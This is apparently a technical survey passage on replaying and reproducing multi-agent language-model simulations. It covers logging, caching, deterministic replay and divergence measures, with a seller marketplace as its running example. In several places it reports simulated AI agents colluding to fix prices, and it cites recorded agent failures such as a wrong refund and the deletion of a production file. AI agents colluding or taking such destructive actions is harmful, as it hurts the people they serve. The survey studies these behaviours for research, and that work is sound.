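Many differences never affect an outcome. If seller 2's remark changes from "my price is firm" to "my price is final", the other sellers may well ask the same prices as before. Even a changed price may not affect which sales happen. If seller 2 asks $95 instead of $94 and its buyer bids $97, the sale still goes ahead. Whether the difference survives depends on the market's rules. If the buyer pays the bid, the trade record is the same in both runs. If the trade price is midway between the bid and the ask, it rises from $95.50 to $96, and all the agents read a different number.

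A researcher can remove some of the routes by which a difference spreads by letting only parsed prices pass between agents. A changed word would then affect only the agent that wrote it. But this would prevent the sellers from discussing prices, which is the behaviour the marketplace is meant to test.

It helps to measure agreement at several levels. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) uses an exact agreement rate for the share of prompts that produce identical tokens and a semantic agreement rate for the share that produce the same final answer. In the marketplace, a researcher could compare the text of each message, then its price, then the round's trades. If texts differ from round 3 onward but trades match until round 11, the differences did not affect trades for eight rounds.

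Some simulations also return to similar overall behaviour after a disturbance. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which a language model influenced the cars' speeds. Changing one car's initial speed by 1.33 metres per second made a temporary difference, but variation in speed late in the run was almost the same with the change (1.98 metres per second) as without it (1.99). In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), three 200-round simulations received unrelated text at intervals. The conversations moved away from their usual subjects for a while, then returned to the same narrow range.

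Neither result implies an exact replay, since the cars could have been in different places and the agents could have used different words. In the conversation experiment, the added passages also never entered the agents' stored memories, which made recovery easier. Both simulations preserved a statistic of the run, which is enough for some research questions but not for finding out who first proposed a price.

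### Branch points in a committee

An exact replay shows that a run is repeatable, but not how easily it could have gone another way. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) investigated this in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, using a committee of five agents that discussed three designs for universal health coverage over 20 rounds and then chose one. All five used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding. Each message included a line with the agent's preferences, which the program parsed and passed on with the text.

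Shimao and Khern-am-nuai first checked that undisturbed replays were identical to the original. They then selected tokens with low and high top-two margins near the start of five messages, and altered the model's internal state as it generated each one:

h′ = h + ε‖h‖v

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far in a late layer of the model, ‖h‖ is its length, v is a direction vector of length 1, and ε sets the size of the disturbance relative to ‖h‖. The run counted as branching if any of the next ten tokens differed from the original.

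Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (12%) and high-margin positions in none of 2,560. These totals include trials with no disturbance, which served as a check. The rate depended heavily on the size of the disturbance:

| Size of disturbance (ε) | Low-margin branches | High-margin branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
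| 1 | 334 of 640 | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches came from disturbances as large as the internal state. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the state in the direction that narrows the margin, 43% of trials branched, compared with 2.5% in the opposite direction.

A repeat of the test used tokens that carry content, since the first few tokens of a message may be formatting or punctuation. Low-margin tokens branched in 136 of 1,260 trials, and high-margin tokens again branched in none. The contrast also held in five other policy scenarios and in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

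To find out whether a branch affects the committee's decision, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued the discussion to the end from 15 low-margin branches. The text remained different from the original in all 15. Preferences or the decision changed in four, and three of these ended with a different final decision. The median distance between the original and altered preferences was above zero, so more than half of the continuations moved at least slightly, and the count of four presumably omits small shifts. All 16 undisturbed continuations reproduced the original discussion and decision exactly.

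The result shows that one altered token can change a committee's decision, but not how often this happens, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected branches that had already occurred. Even in a random sample, three out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from 4% to 48%. Their disturbances were also artificial and not designed to imitate rounding errors.

It is also unclear whether the committee made the differences larger, because the experiment included no comparison with a single agent working on the same problem or with a committee whose members couldn't read one another's messages. A single agent might have changed its decision just as often.

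### Measuring how committees diverge

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured how far apart whole runs move. They also used committees of five agents, 20 rounds and three policy options, with 12 scenarios on subjects such as health, immigration and climate. After each round they averaged the agents' preferences. If one run's committee gives the options weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the two are √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 apart. Averaging over all pairs of runs gives

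D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ‖m_i(t) − m_j(t)‖

where R is the number of runs, usually 20, and m_i(t) is the committee's average preference in run i after round t. Shimao and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A positive slope, λ, means that the runs tended to move apart. Over the 17 intervals between these rounds, the fitted distance grows by a factor of e^(17λ).

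On their own deterministic server, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exact reruns were identical throughout. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes, and checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. The committees still diverged in nearly every scenario, and in several they often reached different decisions.

Some of this divergence may have come from the wording itself. Each agent received the scenario again in every round, so a rephrased sentence could influence the whole discussion, not just its start. Restoring the original wording after round 1 would separate this continuing influence from the effect of a different start. When Shimao and colleagues had agents judge the scenarios once, without discussion, decisions often depended less on the wording. This pattern didn't hold in every setting, but it suggests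 that discussion tends to add to the initial differences.

They also ran committees on hosted models at temperature 0, this time with exactly the same prompts. The runs still diverged. In one of the health scenarios, the slopes were:

| Committee | Slope without roles | Growth over 17 intervals | Slope with roles | Growth over 17 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0221 | 1.5 times | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
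| Five different models | 0.0947 | 5.0 times | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The roles gave each agent a different concern, such as welfare or security, and made one agent the chair. They increased divergence in the committee of identical models but reduced it in the mixed one, so more variety doesn't always make a committee less stable. The rows are hard to compare because the mixed committee used models from four developers, and some of these models may vary more between identical calls than GPT-4.1-mini does.

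Positive slopes on hosted models are also weak evidence of amplification. Every call can introduce a new difference, so the runs would move apart even if earlier differences never grew. As a rough benchmark, if each round added an independent random step of the same typical size, D(t) would grow with the square root of t, and fitting the same line over rounds 3 to 20 would give a slope of about 0.051. Two of the four slopes are close to this value and one is lower. The fourth, 0.0947, is higher but still slightly below the 0.102 that steady linear growth would produce. Shimao and colleagues accept that the hosted runs are weaker evidence of amplification than those on the deterministic server.

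By default, each prompt in Shimao and colleagues' experiments contained the last 15 arguments. Cutting this to three slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one slowed it in both scenarios where they tried it. This suggests that repeated use of old arguments helps differences persist. But shortening memory to control replay also changes the behaviour under study. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping the agents' memories ended collusion.

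A positive slope is not enough to show chaos in the mathematical sense, which is usually measured by the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential rate at which two trajectories separate when they start almost infinitely close together. Twenty rounds are too few to establish a long-run rate, and rephrasing a scenario isn't an almost infinitely small change. Preference weights are also bounded, so the distance between committees can't grow exponentially for long. Shimao and colleagues call their slope an operational index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos.

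### When interaction amplifies or reduces differences

Taillandier and colleagues argue that interaction can either magnify the flaws of individual agents or reduce them. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found both effects in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator 0.

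Ye and colleagues changed only the format of the agent's persona in the prompt, presenting it as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The persona was a short description of a strategic player who seeks the highest long-term payoff. They measured sensitivity as the absolute change in the cooperation rate between two formats. Each model first played against four fixed strategies, and they averaged the changes across those four. It then played against another copy of itself.

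| Model | Prose or list: fixed opponents | Prose or list: two copies | Prose or table: fixed opponents | Prose or table: two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.074 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation fell from 98% with the prose format to 23% with the list. Reciprocity is a plausible explanation. If each player copies the other's last move, one defection leads to others for the rest of the game, whereas an opponent that always cooperates does not retaliate. Reciprocity can also hide a difference between formats. The two copies cooperated almost all the time with either prose or a table, even though these formats produced very different behaviour against fixed opponents.

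The design somewhat exaggerates the role of interaction, because both players received the new format when two copies played each other, but only one did when a copy played a fixed strategy. Keeping the original prose for one of the two copies would show how much of the increase comes from reciprocity. The formats also differed slightly in wording, and the program recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a response after one retry, so formatting errors could have affected the results.

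In a second simulation, 100 agents posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. When Ye and colleagues changed GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, the agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, so comparing action types alone would have shown almost no change. But the agents addressed the same person only 55.1% of the time, and replies between agents with different opinions became more common.

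These experiments test deliberate changes to prompts rather than numerical noise. Ye and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each condition and used a temperature of 0.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A change in the average shows that the format matters across many runs, but not how far a single token flip would spread.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested interaction more directly by comparing groups whose members could see earlier choices with groups whose members couldn't. Agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, eight separate groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Another eight saw the songs ranked by that number, and one group of 1,440 agents had no such information.

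Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the independent agents, which did not interact, into two groups of 720, and each song received nearly the same share of recommendations in both. When agents could see earlier recommendations, the shares varied more between groups for all 13 models. In the ranked condition, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did, again for every model.

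When agents choose independently, hundreds of other recommendations outweigh one agent's chance recommendation of a weak song. If later agents can see that recommendation, they may recommend the same song, and the group's size then does less to average out chance differences. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were less susceptible to this effect on average. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 didn't make the other models' outcomes more predictable in the ranked condition.

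The differences between groups came from sampling, random personas and the order of the titles, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a single flipped token either. But it shows that interaction can make an outcome much less repeatable even when the model, songs and procedure stay the same.

### Consequences for replay

These studies introduced differences of several kinds, and each kind has its own consequence for someone who wants to reproduce a run.

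| Study | What differed between runs | Consequence for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch size | Without deterministic inference, re-execution is unlikely to match over thousands of tokens |
| Shimao and Khern-am-nuai | One injected disturbance | A mismatch at a close call can change the final decision, but often doesn't |
| Shimao and colleagues, own server | Nothing, then the scenario's wording | A whole committee run can be exactly repeatable and still depend on minor wording |
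| Shimao and colleagues, hosted models | Nothing under the researchers' control | Temperature 0 is not enough for exact replay |
| Ye and colleagues | Persona format, plus sampling | A re-execution needs the original prompts, including their formatting |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Sampling, personas and title order | A new run may produce a different collective outcome even with the same procedure |

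When a re-execution fails under greedy decoding, the first token that differs is the best place to start. If the prompt before it already differs, the cause lies in the simulation's own inputs, such as a timestamp or the order of messages. If the prompt is identical and the original margin was tiny, a rounding difference is the likely explanation. A large margin suggests a bigger change, since 99.9% of the margin shifts in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 test were no larger than 0.375. If a token with a margin of 3 changes, the researcher should suspect different weights, a different chat template or a changed setting before rounding. Later mismatches are much less informative because by then the agents are responding to different histories.

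## Recording model responses and replaying a run from the log

In a log replay, the simulation's code gets a saved response at every model call, so server load, silent updates and even the model's retirement don't affect the replay.

Some work on agents uses "record and replay" in a different sense. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a system that summarises how an agent completed a task and uses the summary to guide an agent through similar tasks. The system is meant to make agents more reliable on new tasks, so the second execution doesn't have to match the first.

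### Contents of a log

A log has to hold everything that enters the simulation from outside its own code, along with the state in which the run started.

| Item | What to save | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Instructions, memories, opening prices and code version | The first prompts differ |
| Prompt | The complete request, including the history | Nobody can check that a response belongs to the request |
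| Model identifier | The name requested and the name returned | The version is unknown |
| Settings | The values requested and the values actually sent | A changed default goes unnoticed |
| Response | The full output and the reason it stopped | The run needs a fresh model call |
| Tool results | The tool's name, its arguments and its result | Changed data enters the run |
| Clock readings | Every time value that the code used | Prompts and expiry times differ |
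| Random draws | The seeds or the values drawn | Tie-breaks and opening prices differ |
| Message order | The order in which the program handled messages | A different seller may make the sale |

Saving the prompts is useful even though the code builds them again during replay, because comparing the rebuilt prompt with the saved one is the easiest way to discover that something is missing from the log. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool called TRACE that saves both the context assembled before each model call and the request sent to the provider. It also saves the requested and returned model names, and it hides the logging program from the agent.

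*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several existing log formats and finds that none keeps the structured content needed to replay an agent's requests word for word. Some focus on the agent's behaviour and others on the load it places on a server. The paper's format records complete messages, tool definitions, settings and timestamps, and comes with a public collection of 10,056 sessions containing 241,674 model calls.

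For open models, it is better to save token IDs as well as text. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) save inputs this way in *AgentReplay* because converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. They also record the dependencies between calls directly from the program that runs the agents. If seller 3's message arrives just before buyer 2's request, timestamps alone don't show whether buyer 2 read the message.

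Dependencies don't fully determine the order of messages either. The ten messages in one round of the marketplace don't depend on each other, so they could arrive in any order, and that order can decide a sale. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a replay system for multi-agent programs. SymTrace therefore saves the observed order separately from the dependencies.

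The log is small. If the marketplace's prompts average 3,000 tokens and each token takes about four bytes, 200 calls fill about 2.5 MB. Privacy may be a bigger concern, since the log contains everything the agents read. Chawla and Koul remove secrets before they store a record. A replay then has to redact its requests in the same way before comparing them with the log, or any request that contained a secret will fail to match.

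### Reasoning text that providers withhold

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and customers of the largest providers can't save all of that reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* page states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A display setting determines whether the response contains a summary or an empty field. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, leave the field empty by default, so a researcher who wants summaries in the log must request them before the run. A different model writes the summaries, so they are weaker evidence of why an agent acted than the full reasoning would be.

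Instructing the agents to write out their reasoning in their messages is an unreliable workaround. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the response text.

OpenAI doesn't return reasoning text through its API either, although it reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. Both companies can provide the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer sends back in later calls so the model can continue from it. The log should keep these encrypted blocks unchanged. If a researcher resumes a run partway through without them, the agents may lack some of the context the original agents had.

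According to OpenAI, only models in the same family can reuse the encrypted reasoning text, so reasoning from GPT-5.6 doesn't carry over to GPT-5.5. By default, GPT-5.6 models include available reasoning from earlier turns in the next prompt, while older models leave it out. Each response has a field showing which setting was used, and the log should include that field.

OpenAI can also keep the conversation history on its own servers. The simulation then sends only the newest message and the previous response's identifier, so a log of these requests lacks most of the prompt. Sending the complete history with every call avoids this.

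None of this prevents log replay, because the simulation's code acted only on the visible response, but it does limit what an investigator can learn. If seller 2 raised its price in round 7 without explanation, the reason may be in the log, but in an encrypted block that only the provider can read.

### How a response cache works

A response cache is a store of earlier responses that a program searches by request. It handles each model call in four steps:

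1. Normalise the request. The program puts the fields in a fixed order and encodes them in a standard way, so that two requests with the same content become the same string of characters.
2. Hash the string with a function such as SHA-256.
3. Look up the code in the store.
4. Return the stored response if there is one. Otherwise, either call the model and save the new response, or stop with an error.

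*The Log is the Agent* describes a system that hashes each model call's system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. It looks up tool calls by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. The model-call hash should also cover temperature and similar settings, or a run at a temperature of 1 could receive responses that the model generated at 0.

Normalisation should never alter the text of the prompt, including its line breaks and bullet points, because Ye and colleagues found that the format of a persona could change how often agents cooperated. A cache that ignored such differences would return a response that the model had given to a different prompt.

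### Cache errors that distort results

Most developers use caches to save money, but caches can produce false results in a simulation. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that a typical cache, such as the one in the LangChain programming framework, stores a single response for each prompt. In round 1 of the marketplace, the four sellers may have identical prompts. If the cache is on, all four then receive the first seller's ask of $94, and they appear to coordinate before they have communicated.

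The remedy is to add the labels that can generate each call's seed (run, agent, round and attempt) to the lookup key, but not to the prompt. Storing a list of four responses and returning them in sequence is less safe, because the sellers receive one another's messages if their calls reach the cache in a different order during replay.

A timestamp causes the opposite error. If every prompt includes the current time, no request in the replay has the same hash as its original, and all 200 lookups fail. A cache that calls the model after a failed lookup will then re-execute the whole run without warning, and the researcher may mistake the new run for a log replay. Using a simulated clock, or returning the recorded time whenever the code reads the clock, prevents this. Randomly generated identifiers in prompts need the same treatment.

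The third error makes copies of one run look like independent evidence. Suppose a researcher runs the marketplace 100 times at a temperature of 1 with a shared cache. The first run fills the cache, and the other 99 start with the same prompts, so they receive the same responses. If the sellers colluded in the first run, they collude in all 100. A standard calculation would put the true rate of collusion above 96%, although the researcher has observed only one independent run.

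Dai and colleagues designed a cache called Mnimi to prevent this. It stores a sequence of independent responses for each prompt and lets the programmer choose between repeatable and independent requests. A repeatable request always starts at the beginning of the sequence. An independent request continues from where the last one stopped, and calls the model when the stored responses run out. In their example, the prompt asks for a number between 1 and 1,000 and the cache already holds 131 and 561. Every repeatable request for one number returns 131. Once an independent request has used both stored numbers, the next one gets 452 and 980 from the model.

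The marketplace needs independent responses for different sellers and runs, but the same responses when someone replays a run. Mnimi can do both by saving the whole sequence of responses to disk, so that rerunning the entire study produces the same responses in the same places. It doesn't yet coordinate calls that reach the cache at the same time, so the agents would have to make their calls one at a time.

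A carefully used cache saves a lot of money. Dai and colleagues tested theirs on a program that repairs ambiguous programming problems. The first run cost $1.10 and took 1,716 seconds of model time. Replaying it cost nothing and gave identical results. When they then raised the number of candidate programs for each problem from 20 to 40, the cached version cost $0.84, half the price of starting over. However, the larger study reuses the first 20 programs, so its results aren't an independent check on the smaller one.

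### Strict and permissive replay

A replay program needs a rule for requests that don't match the log. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of tool responses is not enough if the agent might make different requests the second time. *The Log is the Agent* offers two rules in ActiveGraph, a system that logs a sequence of events and calculates the current state by applying them in order. Each event has an identifier, a type, a timestamp, the name of the component that produced it and a link to the event that caused it.

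In permissive mode, the program reads the events from the log and returns the stored response to each matching request. If a researcher has edited a prompt, its hash no longer matches, so the program makes a fresh call and logs the result as a new event. This is convenient for trying out changes, but a researcher who wants a pure log replay should check afterwards that the program made no fresh calls.

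In strict mode, the replay reruns the simulation's code and compares each event the code produces with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference and reports the event. Model and tool responses still come from the log, so a difference must come from the code or from an input that the log lacks.

Suppose the marketplace's code sets each ask to expire five minutes after the current time. Permissive replay takes the expiry times from the log and reports no problem. Strict replay recalculates them and stops at the first ask in round 1 because the new time differs from the logged one. The researcher can then change the code to use the event's recorded timestamp.

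A strict replay can succeed even when the run depends on a hidden input, if that input happens to have the same effect both times. For example, if the code checks the clock only to decide whether the market is open, a replay at noon will match an original run from 11 a.m., but a replay at midnight will not. *The Log is the Agent* therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. A strict replay is more informative when it is done on a different day and a different computer.

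The system's demonstration is an investment research task with 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two executions produced byte-identical logs. Both used prerecorded responses, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but does not test it with a live model. The paper also leaves open how to order events when several agents write to the log at once, a problem that designers of multi-agent simulations have to solve.

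Luan and colleagues address order by requiring each request to match the log in both position and content. If the next request doesn't match the next record, the replay stops instead of searching ahead for one that does. This detects a change of order but doesn't prevent one, because the agents' program still decides which agent acts next. In the marketplace, saved responses return almost instantly, so ten simultaneous calls may finish in a different order than in the original run. The simplest solution is to have the matching program process each round's messages in the recorded order.

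### Cut-point replay

Chawla and Koul use the term "cut-point replay" for running part of a recorded run live with new code. Their Chronicle system divides a run at boundaries, the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer marks each boundary in the code. Each time the program reaches one, Chronicle saves the input and output and numbers the visit, so the third visit to a boundary called "agent" becomes agent[3]. The developer then lists the visits to run live.

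Chawla and Koul tested this on six recorded failures, including a refund for the wrong amount, a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file. Each failure consisted of a model call, a tool call and a second model call. They replayed all six entirely from the log 20 times, with no differences and no model calls. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call.

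The cut-point tests used the first model response from the log and ran the tool and the second model call live. They failed with the original faulty tool and passed with a corrected one in all six cases. They also passed after harmless edits. A comparison method that took every result from the log failed all three versions of the tool, because it never ran the tool's code and always returned the recorded harmful result.

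Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference to the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, and 31 altered details such as a status label, but the tool still blocked the harmful action. A recorded failure therefore makes a good test for that failure, but it covers only one input, so a correction that stops one oversized trade could still let a different one through.

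The main limit of these experiments is that they simulated the model calls, so the 20 identical replays show only that Chronicle returns what it saved. The recordings were also only three steps long, with no loops or second agent.

Chronicle checks how often the program reaches each boundary but not in what order, a weakness that matters more with several agents. If all four sellers use a boundary called "seller" and two of them reach it in swapped order, the count is still correct, but each receives the other's message. Giving every seller its own boundary name would prevent this. Chawla and Koul suggest checking the overall order, but the tested version doesn't do so.

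### Changing one message in round 7

Suppose the four sellers in a recorded marketplace run end up asking the same high price. In round 7, seller 2 asked $97 and added, "None of us should go below $96." A researcher wants to know whether that remark mattered, so she replaces it with "Good quality, ready to ship" and keeps the price at $97.

The first six rounds happened before the change, so all 60 of their responses remain valid. The other nine responses in round 7 also remain valid, because agents see one another's messages only in the next round. The matching program runs again with the altered message and produces the same trades, since it reads only prices. The buyers' prompts in round 8 are therefore unchanged, and their six recorded responses remain valid. The three other sellers now read a different remark, and seller 2 has a different message in its own history, so all four need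 new responses.

If the researcher also changes the price and this changes the trades, the recorded responses stop matching the run sooner, because every agent reads the list of trades.

| Part of the run | Calls | Only the remark changes | The trades change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–6 | 60 | Recorded | Recorded |
| Round 7, other nine agents | 9 | Recorded | Recorded |
| Round 7, seller 2 | 1 | Replaced | Replaced |
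| Round 8, buyers | 6 | Recorded | Fresh |
| Round 8, sellers | 4 | Fresh | Fresh |
| Rounds 9–20 | 120 | Fresh, unless a prompt still matches exactly | Fresh |

Returning the old responses after their prompts have changed would produce nonsense. For example, a buyer might complain about a sale that never took place in the new version.

The altered run needs up to 124 fresh responses in the first case and 130 in the second. One continuation is weak evidence of the new remark's effect, because the recorded ending was only one of many that could have followed round 7. If prices stayed high to the end in 60% of continuations with the original remark, a single continuation with the new remark would have a 40% chance of ending without high prices even if changing the remark had no effect.

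The researcher should therefore generate many continuations with the new remark and many with the original one, then compare how often prices stay high. The number she needs depends on the size of the effect she wants to detect. In both groups it is better to generate everything from round 8 onward, including the buyers' messages, because reusing the same six bids in every continuation would make the result depend on one chance draw. If she controls the sampler, she can also use the same sampling noise for matching pairs of continuations.

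A hundred continuations from the log take 13,000 model calls, compared with 20,000 for a hundred complete runs. As in Cahyono's experiments, the shared history also makes the continuations easier to compare, because any differences between them arise after the replayed part.

The fresh calls go to the model that the provider currently serves under the recorded name. If the provider has changed that model, the two groups are still comparable, but the result describes how the new model continues a history generated by the old one. If the provider has retired the model, it can't be used to continue the run.

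A replay can also fail to restore data stored outside the simulation's memory. Luan and colleagues note that returning a recorded success message for a write operation doesn't write anything. If the marketplace keeps its trades in a database, a log replay of the first six rounds may leave the database empty, and the live agents in round 8 would find no trades. The researcher has to restore a saved copy of the database or let the replay write to a fresh one.

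### Evidence on restarting from the middle

Luan and colleagues measured how much a recorded history helps reproduce a failure. They collected 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek's hosted V4-Flash model at temperature 0. They had annotators mark the step where each failure began, then reran every attempt three times from the beginning and three times from just before the marked step, taking the earlier steps from the log.

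| Method | Same failure in a single attempt | Same failure in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-execution | 68.0% | 41.4% |
| Recorded history, then live | 80.8% | 52.4% |

The improvement was modest partly because most failures began early. In 71% of cases, the log supplied only two or three steps. With these short histories, the replay beat full re-execution by about 10 percentage points in single attempts, but with nine or more recorded steps the advantage grew to 26 points. A continuation from round 7 of the marketplace has a much longer history than most of these cases, but it may not benefit as much, because the sellers' later decisions might depend more on chance than on the history.

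Changes outside the model also contributed to the remaining failures to reproduce. In one case, Wikipedia's API answered the original request normally but returned an error during the replay. In another, three attempts with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, which adds some error. Luan and colleagues checked 72 of its judgments and found five clear mistakes, all of them missed matches.

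The same study shows why one successful rerun is poor evidence that a correction works. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 originally successful attempts three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. They also reran the originally failed attempts up to three times without changes, and 6.9% of them succeeded. In one of these successes, the agents never found the records they needed to answer a question about snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, but their answer based on general weather patterns was accepted.

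### Finding the message that caused collusion

The researcher chose seller 2's remark because it looked suspicious, but she could test every step the same way. Shah's Causal Agent Replay can have the model decide again from an unchanged history, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from a given step onward. It reports each effect with a confidence interval.

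Letting seller 2 decide again in round 7 shows how much depended on that decision, given the remarks that seller 2 would plausibly make. Forcing a remark that the researcher wrote shows the effect of that wording, even if seller 2 would never have chosen it.

Shah's rule is to pick the last step with a measurable effect, because the step with the largest effect isn't necessarily the one to blame. Rerunning a seller's decision in round 3 also reruns all the later decisions, so an irrelevant message in round 3 can seem to prevent collusion.

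This rule can mislead when collusion takes two sellers. Suppose seller 1 proposes a price in round 7, seller 2 accepts in round 8, and collusion follows only if both do so. Each would make the same choice again with probability 0.3, whatever the other does. The chances of collusion are then:

- 1 with both recorded choices kept
- 0.3 if only seller 2 decides again
- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if seller 1 decides again, because seller 2's later choice then happens afresh too

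The measured effects, 0.91 for seller 1 and 0.7 for seller 2, add up to 1.61, although the two choices together raised the chance of collusion by only 0.91. The rule would also name seller 2 alone.

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total fairly. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the recorded choices could be fixed. Fixing seller 1's choice first raises the chance of collusion from 0.09 to 0.3, a gain of 0.21. Fixing it second raises the chance from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. The average is 0.455, and by symmetry seller 2 gets the same. Shah tested the method on an artificial case with two such steps and obtained 0.44 and 0.45. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91.

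Calculating Shapley values requires many more continuations than the simpler rule, because the outcome must be estimated for many combinations of fixed and fresh steps. For a marketplace run with 80 seller messages, it would be sensible to use the simpler rule first and calculate Shapley values only for a few messages that seem to matter.

### What a matching log replay proves

If a strict replay matches the log from beginning to end, the recorded inputs are enough to produce every trade and state in it, and the surrounding code is deterministic, at least under the conditions of the two executions. If the log is genuine, the researcher can also establish what information each seller had received when it set its price. The replay gives no evidence of what the model would do if it were run again, because the model doesn't run during a replay.

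Fresh calls can supply that evidence without rerunning the whole simulation. Shah recommends reporting an action-match rate for replays that use a live model. In the marketplace, the researcher could send each of the 200 recorded prompts to the model again and count how often the new message contains the same price as the recorded one. Every call gets the original history, so one mismatch can't cause others.

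If 190 of the 200 prices match, the rate is 95%. Even at that rate, all 200 would match only about once in 28,000 attempts if the matches were independent. The rate doesn't measure changes in the remarks, which other sellers read.

An unchanged model can still have a low agreement rate. If a seller chooses $94 with probability 0.6 and $95 with probability 0.4, two independent draws agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The researcher should measure the rate soon after the original run and use it as a baseline. If the rate was 80% in March and is 60% in September with the same settings, the model or its serving system has probably changed.

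Researchers who have the model's weights can learn more by making the model process the recorded run. Pan and colleagues do this with forced-token replay. At each position, the model calculates its logits and selects a token as usual, but the system then replaces that token with the recorded one, so the text stays the same as in the original run.

The method is meant for comparing the speed of servers, which is difficult when the agents do different work each time. In tests, a coding agent attempted two tasks 50 times each with greedy decoding. On one task, 31 of the 50 attempts got stuck in unproductive loops, and the standard deviation of the total running time was 115% of the mean. With forced tokens and fixed tool delays, the standard deviation fell to 1.3% of the mean.

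The same technique could help a safety researcher, because the logits show how likely each recorded token was. Suppose seller 2's first collusive price had a probability of 0.02, given what it had read. The log shows that the seller asked that price, but about 49 in 50 new calls with the same prompt would produce something else.

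## Comparing repeated runs when exact replay is unavailable

Measuring how often sellers in a market collude takes many runs, which a log replay can't provide. Someone else can reproduce the result by running the same simulation again and finding collusion at about the same rate. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, call this distributional reproducibility. They also name a looser goal, semantic stability, which lets the wording vary as long as the meaning or the task's outcome stays the same.

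### The run as the unit of analysis

Suppose a marketplace run counts as collusive if the sellers coordinate and the average trade price over the last five rounds is at least $3 above the competitive level. Each run then gives a single yes or no. An agreement in round 7 can raise every later ask, so the run's 80 asks (four sellers over 20 rounds) are largely evidence about one event and should not be treated as 80 independent observations.

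A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If a run contains m observations whose correlation with one another is ρ, the variance of their average is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 80 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 24.7. Thirty runs contain 2,400 asks, but these provide only as much information as about 97 independent asks. If every run were entirely collusive or entirely competitive, ρ would be 1 and the 2,400 asks would be equivalent to 30 independent ones.

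In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculate one value per run, such as a cooperation rate, and compare 30 runs per condition. They test for significance with the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the ranks of these values. They chose it partly because every run in some conditions gave the same value, which can make an ordinary t-test impossible to calculate.

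### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether sellers collude more often when they can read one another's remarks. If the true rates are p₁ without remarks and p₂ with them, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

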